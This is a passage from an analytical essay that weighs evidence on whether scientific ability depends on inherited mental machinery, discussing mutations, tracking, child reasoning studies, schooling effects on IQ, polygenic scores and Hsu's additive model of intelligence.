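The same thing happens naturally in people. Some women have two slightly different versions of an opsin gene on their two X chromosomes, so they have four kinds of cone. In principle they could see differences between colours that look identical to everyone else, an ability called tetrachromacy. Gabriele Jordan and colleagues tested 24 of these women in 2010, and only one showed the ability in all their tests. An extra kind of cone evidently doesn't guarantee an extra ability, even when the rest of the visual system could use it. The fourth opsin may usually be too similar to one of the others to help much.

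### One gene and a larger cortex

ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have, affects the size of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that is especially large in humans. According to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*, a copying error duplicated part of an older gene about five million years ago, and a later single-letter change gave the resulting protein a new ending. Scientists who insert ARHGAP11B into an animal are therefore adding the result of both mutations at once.

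The gene acts on basal progenitors, cells that divide to produce nerve cells. It doubled the number of these progenitors in mouse embryos. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* reports that it nearly tripled their number in ferrets. The ferrets also produced nerve cells for longer and had more of them in the upper layers of the cortex. Marmosets, which are small monkeys, normally still have smooth brains at the stage the researchers studied, but those with the human gene had a larger neocortex that had begun to fold, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*.

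The marmosets were fetuses, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. But *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* describes a line of mice that carried the gene, grew up with a larger neocortex, and did better on cognitive tests.

In all these animals, ARHGAP11B increased the number of cells of types the brain already produced. No one has reported that it gave a mouse a mechanism for language, or any other mechanism that mice lack. But if much of the difference between human and chimpanzee minds comes from having more cortex, then a few genetic changes like this contributed a good deal to human intelligence.

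The opsin and ARHGAP11B changes are both useful because the brain can learn to use a new signal or additional nerve cells. The more general a brain's capacity to learn, the more a single mutation can add, because nothing else has to change to fit it. This weakens any defense of premise 2 that compares the mind to an engine, in which a new part is useless unless the parts around it change as well.

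### Reports of mutations that raise ability

A few reports link a single mutation to higher cognitive ability in people. In one, from 2007, Sanjay Sisodiya and colleagues tested a family with an inherited eye disease caused by a mutation in RIMS1, a gene that helps nerve cells release chemical signals. Affected members did unusually well on tests of several mental abilities.

Sisodiya and colleagues thought other explanations were unlikely, but they called for more work before anyone accepted a role for the gene. They looked for RIMS1 mutations in the highest scorers from a separate population sample and found none. One family is too little evidence for such a role, because relatives share a home and many other genes, and people who are losing their sight may get more practice at remembering what they hear.

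Animal experiments can avoid these problems. In 1999 Joe Tsien's group at Princeton gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor involved in memory. The mice learned faster and remembered longer than normal mice in several tests, although another group later found that they were also more sensitive to lasting pain. If the effect in the RIMS1 family is real, it is probably similar. Both genetic changes would strengthen existing connections between nerve cells without adding a new mechanism.

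### A more exact premise

In fruit flies, a single mutation in a gene called Antennapedia makes legs grow on the head in place of antennae. A leg has many coordinated parts, but flies already have all the genes for making legs, and the mutation merely activates them in the wrong place. One mutation can therefore produce an extra copy of a complex design, provided that the species already has the design.

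The original wording, that a new mutation cannot add to complex machinery, is therefore too strong. A version that fits the evidence is:

Premise 2, as restated, is that a single new mutation can disable a complex mechanism, or extend or amplify an existing one, but does not supply a new one with many coordinated parts. A mutation can extend or amplify a mechanism by changing how strongly it works, how much of it there is, where it develops or what signals it receives.

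The last sentence rests on probability, since nothing makes such a mutation strictly impossible, but neither the opsins nor ARHGAP11B is a counterexample.

The restated premise rules out a physicist born to parents with ordinary minds but with a new many-part mechanism for physics. It allows for a physicist with a rare mutation that makes the usual machinery larger or more effective, which would be a difference of degree, though possibly a big one. The hardest case for the interim conclusion would be a scientist with a single new part that other people lack, something like a fourth opsin, though this would be a small difference in machinery. Searches for genes behind high intelligence have not found such a part, but they were not designed to find one that only one person has.

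## Whether scientific reasoning is inherited or learned

Premise 3 is that scientific reasoning rests on complex inherited machinery. For most of human history nobody did physics, so if the premise is true, the machinery must have evolved for some other purpose. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, found this so puzzling that he stopped believing natural selection had produced the human brain. In 1870 he wrote that "savages" had brains very little inferior to a philosopher's, although he thought they needed brains only slightly better than an ape's. Selection can't prepare a species for future needs, so Wallace concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution.

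Two other answers are less drastic. Hunter-gatherers may have needed scientific reasoning all along, or they may have needed only a strong capacity to learn, and some societies later invented scientific reasoning and taught it. Premise 3 fits the first answer much better than the second.

### Tracking animals

*The Origin of Science* (Liebenberg, 2021) gives the first answer. Liebenberg has hunted with San trackers in the Kalahari and thinks that tracking takes essentially the same intellectual abilities as modern physics. On soft sand, a tracker can follow the prints. In woodland or on hard ground there are few signs, so the tracker has to guess what the animal was doing and where it was going, then look for tracks where they should be if the guess is right. Liebenberg calls this speculative tracking.

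On one hunt, !Xõ trackers were using dogs to pursue a gemsbok, a large antelope. Most antelope run from dogs, but a gemsbok usually backs against a thick bush and fights, which lets the hunters catch up. This one seemed about to fight but kept running. On the way home the hunters found fresh lion tracks near its path, and the next morning one of them suggested that the gemsbok had smelled the lions and thought they were chasing it. The idea can be tested, because it predicts that other gemsbok will also keep running near fresh lion tracks. If the idea is wrong, it will lead hunters to pass up good chances.

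Some trackers also look for general explanations. They point out that steenbok, springbok and gemsbok have pointed hooves, which grip the sand when the animals sprint across open country, while duiker, kudu and eland have rounded hooves, which suit dodging through bushes. When Liebenberg asked other trackers why the tracks differed, they said that God had made them that way. Some of the theories are wrong. One group saw ants carrying live termites into a hole and other ants carrying eggs out of it, and concluded that the ants turned termites into eggs.

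In *The roots of scientific reasoning*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that tracking animals takes much the same reasoning as science, though he denies that it is a science, because hunters want to eat a particular animal and scientists want to understand nature in general. Trackers and physicists both infer things they can't observe and have to invent hypotheses that go beyond the evidence. They also prefer hypotheses that are simple, fit what they already believe and explain a lot. Carruthers concludes that anyone capable of sophisticated tracking has the basic mental equipment for science. He thinks the scientific revolution required printing, money and new beliefs about method, but no major reprogramming of the mind. Lenssen-Erz also compares the methods of Ju|'hoansi trackers in Namibia with scientific inference.

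Carruthers counts the ability to solve differential equations among the "relatively trivial" differences between trackers and scientists. But this difference matters, because many people who fail physics get stuck on the mathematics. Liebenberg acknowledges in *The CyberTracker Story* (2026) that the argument has to show that tracking involves the same reasoning as physics and mathematics. For mathematics, he relies on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that mathematicians, too, proceed by conjecture and criticism. Even if Lakatos is right, someone who is good at guessing where a kudu went and testing the guess may be unable to do the same with symbols.

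It is also unclear how many people can track this well. Liebenberg supposes that a band of ten hunters might have had five reasonable trackers and one or two excellent ones. He cites the anthropologist Richard Lee's figures on the Ju/'hoansi, among whom 17 per cent of hunters aged 15 to 38 made 70 per cent of the kudu kills and almost half made none. Liebenberg infers that hunting kudu takes above-average scientific ability, which would fit the view that such ability belongs to a gifted few.

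But luck would produce much of this pattern. If all the hunters were equally good and kills came at random, just often enough for half of them to have made at least one, the luckiest 17 per cent would still make about 52 per cent of the kills. Among hunters of 39 and over, the more successful half made 70 per cent of the kills, compared with at least 95 per cent in the younger group. Perhaps experience makes up for a lack of talent, as Liebenberg thinks, or perhaps luck evens out over more kills. The hunters probably differed in skill, but the figures are not evidence that half of them lacked a mechanism the others had.

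### Children and the blicket machine

Alison Gopnik, who denies that there is such a thing as general intelligence, has done some of the best-known research suggesting that people reason like scientists from early childhood. In 2001, she, David Sobel and colleagues showed young children a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks, called blickets, were on top of it. Each child saw two demonstrations:

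- In the first, block A set off the machine by itself and block B did not. A and B together then set it off twice.
- In the second, A set off the machine by itself three times. B failed once by itself and then succeeded twice by itself.

In both demonstrations, B was placed on the machine three times, and the machine activated on two of them. A child who only counted how often the machine activated with B on it would judge B the same way in both. But three- and four-year-olds were much more likely to call B a blicket after the second demonstration. They seem to have noticed that A could account for every activation in the first, and scientists use the same reasoning to rule out a rival cause.

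In some versions, children do better than adults. Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues reported in 2014 on how children and adults learned from a machine that needed two blocks at once. Four- and five-year-olds readily applied this rule to new blocks, while adults tended to keep assuming that one block was enough. In 2019, Adrienne Wente, Gopnik and colleagues found that children from poor families in Peru performed much like middle-class American children, so the ability does not depend on a privileged upbringing.

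Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff argue that children are little scientists. Carruthers disagrees, because scientists depend on notebooks, instruments and colleagues who catch their mistakes. Small children have none of these and remember less than adults do. Gopnik and Meltzoff reply that children have far more data than scientists, since they drop, pour and knock things together all day. Carruthers answers that data help only someone who can recall and organise them. He also finds it suspicious that nearly all children arrive at the same theory of other people's minds by the age of four or five. Psychologists spent decades arguing over whether to explain behaviour by mental states at all, yet no child seems to go through a phase of rejecting them. He thinks this knowledge matures from specialised inherited mechanisms, and that scientific reasoning appears later, perhaps only in adolescence, with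 the help of language and imagination.

Both sides of this dispute accept that people ordinarily have the basic ingredients of science, so both positions tend to support premise 3. But drawing the right conclusion from someone else's demonstration is easier than designing one. In 2004, David Klahr and Milena Nigam asked American schoolchildren of about nine to find out what affects how far a ball rolls after leaving a ramp. The children had to learn to change one thing at a time, such as the ramp's steepness, and keep everything else the same. About three-quarters of those taught directly mastered this, but only about a quarter of those left to experiment alone did. If most children need lessons in the controlled experiment, at least one central scientific method is largely taught.

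### The case that science is unnatural

In *The Unnatural Nature of Science* (1992), the biologist Lewis Wolpert argued that science conflicts with common sense almost everywhere. For example, most people find it hard to believe that a bullet fired horizontally over level ground lands at the same time as one dropped from the same height at the same moment (ignoring air resistance). Even years of science lessons don't completely remove such intuitions. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel found in 2012 that university students were slower and less accurate at judging scientific statements that conflict with childhood beliefs than statements that agree with them.

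The philosopher Robert McCauley, in *Why Religion Is Natural and Science Is Not* (2011), distinguishes two ways a skill can become effortless. Walking and recognising faces become effortless through normal development, while reading and chess take long practice. He thinks religion relies mainly on skills of the first kind and so appears in every society, while science relies on skills of the second kind. Science also depends on special institutions, so in his view it is rare and could disappear.

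Wolpert's examples mostly concern the conclusions of science, and ordinary reasoning can lead to surprising conclusions. Galileo asked what would happen if heavy stones fell faster than light ones. Tying a light stone to a heavy one should then slow the heavy one down, but it should also speed it up, because the two together weigh more. Most people can follow this argument, even if they would never have thought of it. McCauley's point about institutions is a stronger objection to premise 3, because it suggests that an isolated person with all the inherited machinery would make little progress in science.

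### What Luria's villagers refused to do

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria tried to find out whether schooling and social change alter reasoning itself. He went to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia while the government was collectivising farms and opening schools. In *The Making of Mind*, he describes interviewing five groups, from illiterate peasants in remote villages to women training as teachers. He talked with people in tea houses and around campfires, and introduced his problems as riddles. According to Glozman, in *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia*, he did the research between 1931 and 1933 but did not publish a book about it until 1974.

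The villagers avoided abstract categories. They called a circle a plate and a triangle a tent, while the trainee teachers used the geometric names. One peasant denied that two round figures were alike, because one was a coin and the other a moon. When Luria asked villagers to group similar objects, they chose things that people use together. If he suggested a more abstract grouping, they generally rejected it and said anyone who sorted things that way was stupid.

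The best-known results come from the book translated as Luria (1976), *Cognitive Development*, and concern syllogisms, which are arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises. Luria told villagers that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Villagers typically replied that they had never been there and that he should ask someone who had. In another problem, the premises were that there are no camels in Germany and that the city of B is in Germany. One man thought B should have camels if it was a large city. When the interviewer repeated that there were none in all of Germany, he suggested that B might be a village with no room for them. People with even a little schooling solved nearly all such problems.

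The villagers refused to accept a stranger's statement for the sake of argument and ignore everything else they knew. Their refusals often contained valid deductions, as when a man reasons that he can speak only about what he has seen, that he has not seen the north, and that he therefore can't speak about its bears. During one interview, a young man who was listening remarked that, going by the interviewer's words, the bears must be white. The villagers may also have had reasons to be cautious, since the interviewers were educated outsiders and the government was taking over people's land.

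Later research supports this reading. The psychologist Sylvia Scribner found that when unschooled villagers argued from the stated premises, they nearly always reached the right answer. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, point out that unschooled people do much better at syllogisms set in an imaginary world. The imaginary setting frees people from having to vouch for the facts, and it could hardly help someone who couldn't deduce. Luria's interviews therefore show that schooling changes when people reason from bare premises, but not that it gives them the ability to reason.

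### School or writing

Luria's groups differed in schooling, literacy, work and age, so he could not tell which of these mattered. Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate literacy from schooling by studying the Vai people of Liberia, and published the results as *The Psychology of Literacy* in 1981. Some Vai learned to read English at school. Others learned a script the Vai had invented, which friends and relatives taught at home and which people used for letters and accounts. Others learned Arabic script to recite the Qur'an.

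On most of the tests, people who knew only the Vai script did not resemble the schooled group, as they should have if writing itself transformed thought. Schooling made people better at syllogisms and especially at explaining their answers. Knowing the Vai script helped with narrower tasks similar to the ways people used it, such as putting together a sentence from syllables spoken one at a time. The Qur'an students were better at memorising lists in order.

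Some effects of schooling look more like a new skill than a change of habit. In a study that Kroupin and colleagues describe, unschooled Kpelle adults in Liberia sorted cards by one feature, such as colour. The researchers then asked them to sort the same cards by another feature, such as shape, and then by a third. All managed the first sort, but 35 per cent didn't make a second and 84 per cent didn't make a third, even with unlimited time.

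Kroupin and colleagues gave a similar task to children in Britain, Bolivia and the Kunene region of Namibia and Angola. British children can usually switch rules by age five. Among children over ten, no British children, one of 41 schooled Kunene children and seven of 20 unschooled Kunene children kept to the old rule. The two Kunene groups came from the same closely related peoples, so genes probably don't explain the difference. However, families who send their children to school may differ in other ways.

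Ten-year-olds in Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, so it would be absurd to conclude that a third of the older unschooled children had less developed minds than British five-year-olds. Kroupin and colleagues think such tests partly measure a culturally specific skill in handling arbitrary rules. In *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, Niebaum (2026) reanalysed their data and found that scores also rose with age among the unschooled children, and that higher scorers in the schooled groups tended to get better marks in maths and reading. So the tests measure more than time spent at school. In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) accept that self-control can be both universal and shaped by culture, and suggest that the tests correlate with maths because maths also involves arbitrary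 rules.

### How much a year of school adds

People who score higher on intelligence tests stay at school longer, so simply comparing the scores of people with more and less schooling exaggerates the effect of schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, using only studies designed to reduce this problem.

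| Comparison | Datasets | Gain per extra year (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar earlier scores but different amounts of schooling | 10 | 1.2 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in compulsory schooling | 12 | 2.1 |
| Children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 20 | 5.2 |

The last figure is probably a poor guide to lasting effects. Many of those tests covered school subjects, on which the gain was 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on other tests. None of the studies measured whether the gains lasted into adulthood. The gains from changes in compulsory schooling showed no sign of fading, even in people tested around age 70.

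Most of the studies measured separate skills, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not say whether schooling raises the g factor or only particular abilities. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. A year of school added the equivalent of about 3 IQ points in knowledge and about 2 each in reasoning and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. It also raised a combined score meant to reflect g. But a combined score can rise because pupils get better at each test separately, so this result doesn't show whether schooling raises g itself.

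Judd and colleagues found no sign that school helped children with high polygenic scores more than those with low ones, or rich children more than poor ones. Their conclusion that schooling leaves children's rank order unchanged goes a little beyond the evidence. The gaps linked to family background and known genetic variants stayed about the same size, but children could still overtake one another for other reasons.

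Other results help put these gains in proportion. *School changes minds* (2026) combined studies of children aged four to nine and found that schooling improved their mental control by about 0.24 standard deviations. Stites, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Effects of Schooling on Memory at Older Ages*, estimate that each extra grade in China raises memory scores in later life by at most 0.12. PsyPost's *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling* reports that even identical twins raised apart can differ widely in IQ when their education differs. But *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, a study of thousands of people, found no lasting anatomical change from extra schooling. A brain scan could easily miss a new skill, but this result doesn't support the idea that school builds machinery large enough to see in the brain's anatomy.

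### The rise in scores over the twentieth century

The jump in Dutch scores between 1952 and 1982 was part of a wider trend, called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined results from 31 countries and found an average gain of about 2.8 IQ points per decade between 1909 and 2013. At that rate, an average person from 1910 would score about 72 by the standards of 2010, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Most people in 1910 were not intellectually disabled, so the rise can't reflect a general improvement in mental machinery.

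The gains varied greatly from test to test. In the second half of the century, American children gained about 24 points on questions about how two things are alike, but only a few points in arithmetic and vocabulary. Flynn used Luria's interviews to explain this. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. Flynn thought people had learned to look at the world through "scientific spectacles", sorting things into abstract classes and taking hypothetical questions seriously.

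In Norway, scores rose among men born up to about 1975 and fell among those born later. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that both trends also appear among brothers born in different years, so neither changes in genes nor changes in which families have more children can explain them. More schooling is part of the explanation. At two points a year, five extra years of schooling would add ten points if the gains add up, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob say no rigorous study has tested whether they do.

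### Mechanisms that people learn from one another

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn from others not only knowledge, habits and techniques but also some of their mental mechanisms, including imitation, language and mindreading (the ability to work out what others think). In her view, genes supply a powerful but fairly ordinary capacity to learn and a strong interest in faces and voices, and children build the distinctively human mechanisms with help from the people around them.

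Reading is her clearest example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so reading can't have its own evolved machinery, and people have to learn it. Yet it otherwise behaves like a mechanism. A fluent reader can't look at a familiar word without reading it, and a stroke can take away the ability to read while leaving speech intact. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in 2010, some of whom had never learned to read or had learned only as adults. The better a person read, the more strongly one patch of the visual cortex responded to written words.

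The evidence on Heyes's other examples is mixed. Deaf children in Nicaragua, brought together in new schools from the late 1970s, created a full sign language that no adult had taught them, which is hard to explain if children have to learn the machinery for grammar from others. But the first signers had few signs for mental states, and as adults many failed a test that most five-year-olds pass, in which they had to predict where someone with a false belief would look for an object. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that these signers improved after learning such signs from younger people. So at least some mindreading seems to depend on what a person learns.

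Twin studies don't settle the question. Carruthers cites one in which genes accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in mindreading among three-year-olds. A later study of 1,116 pairs of five-year-olds, by Claire Hughes and colleagues, found that differences in environment accounted for most of the variation. Even if the two studies agreed, heritability would not show whether a mechanism shared by everyone is inherited or learned.

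### The collective brain

Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna apply a similar idea to invention. They describe a society as a "collective brain", in which new ideas arise mostly because many people exchange and recombine old ones. Henrich illustrates this with two imaginary peoples. Each Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of working out an invention alone, but has only one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance but has ten friends. A friend who has the invention passes it on half the time. If i is the chance of inventing it alone, f is the number of friends and x is the share of people who end up with it, then

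x = i + (1 − i) × [1 − (1 − x/2)ᶠ]

The value of x is about 18 per cent for the Geniuses and about 99.9 per cent for the Butterflies. A visitor who judged the two peoples by their tools would probably think the Butterflies were more intelligent.

The model overstates how easy teaching is, since a person has less than an even chance of learning quantum mechanics from a friend. But experiments support the same conclusion. In one published by Muthukrishna and colleagues in 2013, people learned a difficult image-editing task from those who had done it before them, over ten "generations". Groups in which each learner could study five predecessors improved steadily, while groups in which each learner could study only one did not.

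Liebenberg found that even very experienced trackers sometimes misidentify a track at a glance, but that they usually interpret it correctly when several of them discuss the evidence. Good scientific reasoning therefore depends partly on groups. A physicist's results reflect more than the physicist's own ability, and people in a society without physics may be just as capable of it.

### What is left of premise 3

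The evidence supports a mixed answer to Wallace's puzzle. Seeking causes, inventing explanations and checking them against evidence seem to come with normal human development, though experience improves them. Mathematics, the controlled experiment and a readiness to argue from arbitrary premises depend heavily on teaching. A more accurate version of the premise is:

Premise 3, as restated, is that scientific reasoning depends on complex inherited machinery, including machinery for learning, and on techniques and perhaps mechanisms that people acquire from others.

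The genetic argument applies only to inherited machinery. Recombination doesn't affect skills that a teacher passes on to a pupil, so a small group can keep a complex learned mechanism going for centuries, as scribes did with reading, while everyone around them lacks it. A whole population can also lack it without differing genetically from any other. If "machinery" includes learned mechanisms, the interim conclusion is false as it stands, because scientists have some machinery that many other people don't.

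The argument does make it likely that nearly everyone inherits the means to acquire such mechanisms. Mass schooling supports this, since most children in every population learn to read and calculate when taught properly. But these are primary school skills, and there is much less reason to think that nearly everyone could master university physics, which may also depend on genetic differences in ability. A person may also be born able to acquire a mechanism and lose that ability with age. Deaf people who first encounter a full language as adults, for example, rarely become fluent in it.

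## Whether exceptional scientists differ in degree or in kind

The physicist Hans Bethe thought the mathematician John von Neumann might be "an evolution beyond man". Bethe won a Nobel Prize and worked with von Neumann on the atomic bomb, so he was comparing him with some very able people. If Bethe was right, the interim conclusion is false, because a few scientists have inherited mental machinery that even their colleagues lack. The interim conclusion implies that von Neumann had an extreme version of what everyone has, and that whatever he inherited came mostly from the genes that make ordinary people differ from one another.

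### What genome studies have found

Ordinary differences in test scores are highly polygenic, meaning many genes influence them, each usually with a small effect. The 2017 scan of 35,298 people found only two new variants, but in 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues scanned 269,867 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues found 3,952 variants associated with years of schooling among three million people. If a common variant accounts for 0.01 per cent of the variation in IQ, each copy adds or subtracts about a fifth of a point.

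Savage's team could predict about 5 per cent of the variation in intelligence with a polygenic score. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a newer score that accounts for 16.4 per cent of the variation in reasoning scores in UK Biobank. That is a big improvement, but the newer score is still little help in predicting any one person's intelligence. Guessing that everybody has an IQ of 100 gives a typical error of 15 points (one standard deviation), and using the polygenic score only reduces that error to nearly 14.

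Part of these scores' predictive power comes from the homes and social groups in which people grow up. Comparing siblings removes most of this influence. Each child receives one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random, so the genetic differences between siblings resemble a randomised experiment. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* uses this design to isolate the effects of a person's own alleles. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* combined data from 178,086 siblings and found smaller genetic effects on cognitive ability, schooling and several other traits than in unrelated people.

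Okbay's team found that people's own genes explained only about half of the association between the polygenic score and schooling. The newer polygenic score for intelligence weakens much less when siblings are compared. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, its effect fell by only about 12 per cent, from 0.406 to 0.355 standard deviations of ability for each standard deviation of the score. A person whose polygenic score is one standard deviation above a sibling's therefore scores about 5 IQ points higher on average. Veller (2024), in *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects*, cautions that sibling comparisons average over only some families, or give some more weight than others, so the result may not apply to everyone. The score's effect is also about a third smaller in African Americans, according to Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of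 Cognitive Ability* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that the same common variants matter among high scorers. *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance*, an earlier version of the study of 6,495 British children, found that the influence of common variants grows as children get older, and grows more in those with high scores. We would expect this if exceptional scientists differed from other people in degree, although few of these children can have been as able as von Neumann.

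### Are the differences damage?

Tooby and Cosmides compared ordinary genetic differences to thousands of microscopic lesions in a single design. The genome studies support their view that the differences are numerous and tiny. But if every difference is literally a lesion, a great scientist is just someone whose brain is unusually close to the undamaged design.

Tooby and Cosmides made the weaker claim that most of these differences were neutral and a smaller number were harmful, such as those behind astigmatism and dyslexia. They called a difference neutral if it had no consistent effect on how many descendants people leave. A neutral genetic difference could still affect how well someone does physics, since no ancestor's survival depended on physics.

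The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, puts more weight on harmful variants. He estimates that roughly 10,000 variants account for normal variation in intelligence, and that most of them are fairly rare and lower intelligence. In his data, two people of below-average ability tended to differ at more places in the genome than two people of above-average ability. Rare harmful variants would produce this pattern, because people who carry many of them seldom carry the same ones.

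The data behind this estimate were very noisy. Hsu found that a difference of one standard deviation in ability corresponded to about 40 extra genetic differences, but the random error was between 50 and 100. His sample included only a few thousand people, and he had not published the results.

W. David Hill and colleagues found a better clue in 2018, when they studied about 20,000 members of Scottish families. Relatives share rare variants as well as common ones, so studying families can reveal genetic effects that ordinary scans miss. Hill's team attributed more than half of the genetic variation in intelligence to variants that ordinary scans capture poorly. Many of these are probably rare, and selection tends to keep harmful variants rare. However, relatives also share habits and surroundings, which could inflate the figure. The rare damaging mutations that geneticists can already identify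 in protein-coding DNA explain only about 1 per cent of the variation in adults.

Harmful mutations could therefore account for anywhere from a small part to about half of the genetic variation. Common variants must account for much of the rest, and many of those are better described as alternative settings than as damage.

### Hsu's best possible genome

Hsu thinks people could in principle be as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person. His argument assumes that genetic effects are additive, meaning that each variant adds or subtracts the same amount whatever other variants a person has.

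Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, each has a favourable version with a frequency of 50 per cent, and the environment makes no difference. Everyone has two copies of each, or 20,000 in all, of which an average person has 10,000 favourable ones. The standard deviation is

√(20,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 71 copies

The best possible genome has all 20,000 favourable copies. That is 10,000 more than average, or about 141 standard deviations. (Hsu's own calculation is rougher and gives about 100.) The most extreme of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived should be between 6 and 7 standard deviations above average, and Hsu supposes that von Neumann was at about 6. In this model that takes only about 424 extra favourable copies, so 52 per cent of von Neumann's copies would be favourable rather than the average 50.

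Results from animal and plant breeding make the idea less absurd than it sounds. After more than 100 generations of selection, the gap in oil content between high-oil and low-oil strains of maize was about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day, a rate that probably no wild chicken ever reached.

But the figure of 141 is unreliable. Hsu's method gave about the same number of variants for height as for intelligence. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so the same reasoning implies that the best possible genome for height would make a man nearly 12 metres tall. His bones would break under his weight long before he reached that height. Brains have physical limits too, including how much energy they can use and how large a head can be at birth. Even the farm chicken is close to a limit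 on egg laying, because a hen needs about a day to form an egg.

The assumption of additive effects is also weakest where the calculation depends on it. Hsu expects additive effects partly because most of the relevant variants are rare, so a person seldom has two that interact. That may justify ignoring interactions when comparing ordinary people, but not in a genome that combines thousands of changes nobody has ever had together. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (2021) regards it as unsettled whether effects are mostly additive even in ordinary populations, and notes that much of the evidence comes from height, which may be unusually additive.

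The figure also depends on the assumed frequencies. If the unfavourable versions have a frequency of only 10 per cent, which is closer to what Hsu believes, the best genome is 47 standard deviations above average instead of 141. In any case, an IQ of 2,200 is meaningless, because IQ scores rank people against one another and there is nobody to rank at that level.

Hsu's model nevertheless supports the interim conclusion. He describes an organism as containing many complicated "gadgets" and expects people to differ mainly in how these combine rather than in which ones they have, so on this view even von Neumann had the standard gadgets.

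### How small differences can produce enormous achievements

The mathematician David Bessis agrees that ability is polygenic, but he argues in *Genes can't explain genius* that this leaves little room for enormous gaps, because many small additive effects produce a bell curve. When Usain Bolt set the 100-metre record, he was only 3 per cent faster than the last finisher. But Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, thinks that Terence Tao takes in new mathematics at least ten times faster than he does.

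Bessis infers that genes can't be the main cause of such gaps, and suspects feedback instead. Someone who does well early gains confidence, spends more time on mathematics and gets better at it. In a simple model of feedback, everyone starts with one dollar and each new dollar goes to a random person, but people with more money are more likely to get it. A few people end up with enormous fortunes.

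One reader replied that a talent may be the product of several abilities. If research output is the product of eight abilities, a person who is 50 per cent better than average at each produces about 26 times as much as the average person (1.5⁸). Each ability could still follow a bell curve and depend on ordinary genes whose effects add up. Competition exaggerates differences further, because the unsolved problems in physics are the ones that other physicists failed to solve. Someone slightly better than everyone else may solve several of them, especially when important problems are within reach.

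Feedback, multiplication and competition probably all contribute, and none of them requires new mental machinery. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Duminil-Copin was giving an impression rather than a measurement. Bessis has since withdrawn a story about von Neumann dividing eight-digit numbers at age six, because it appears to be a legend.

### Talents that depend on a combination

The strongest alternative to this view is the theory of emergenesis. Lykken, Bouchard and colleagues (1992) suggest in *Emergenesis* that some traits, possibly including genius, depend on a particular configuration of genes rather than on their sum. Such traits would be genetic but would rarely run in families.

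Suppose a talent requires ten common variants, each carried by half the population and inherited independently. One copy of each is enough, but anyone who lacks even one variant has no trace of the talent. The share of people who have it is then

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about one person in 1,000. An identical twin of such a person has all ten variants too. A brother or sister has about a 73 per cent chance of carrying any given one of them, and so only about a 4 per cent chance of carrying all ten (0.73¹⁰). A child has about a 3 per cent chance if the other parent is a random member of the population.

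The psychologist David Lykken, in *The Genetics of Genius*, gives several examples of people who far outshone their families. Carl Friedrich Gauss, one of the greatest mathematicians, had an illiterate mother and corrected his father's sums at the age of three. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan learned most of his mathematics from two books, and his parents and brother were apparently unexceptional. Lykken's favourite case is the racehorse Secretariat, who won the 1973 Belmont Stakes by more than 30 lengths. Only one of his more than 400 foals came anywhere near him.

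These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because an additive model also predicts that the most exceptional people will have much less exceptional relatives. The IQs of siblings raised together correlate at about 0.47. If von Neumann was 6 standard deviations above average, his siblings should on average have been 2.8 above (6 × 0.47), an IQ of 142, and each would have had only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of matching him. Lykken also admits that there have been families of genius, such as the Bachs and the Bernoullis. Secretariat's daughters were very successful as mothers of racehorses, so he did pass on something useful.

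Comparing identical twins with other siblings is a better test. If a trait depends on combinations of genes, identical twins should be more than twice as similar as siblings, who usually share only part of a combination. Hsu cites IQ correlations, for pairs who grew up apart, of 0.77 for identical twins and 0.38 for siblings. The first is almost exactly double the second, as expected if genetic effects are additive.

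*Thinking positively* looked for combinations at the top of the range in Swedish conscripts who scored in the highest 5 per cent, with an average equivalent to an IQ of 130.

| Relative of a man in the top 5 per cent | Pairs | Relative's average IQ | Chance that the relative is also in the top 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 185 | 121 | 45% |
| Fraternal twin | 196 | 114 | 25% |
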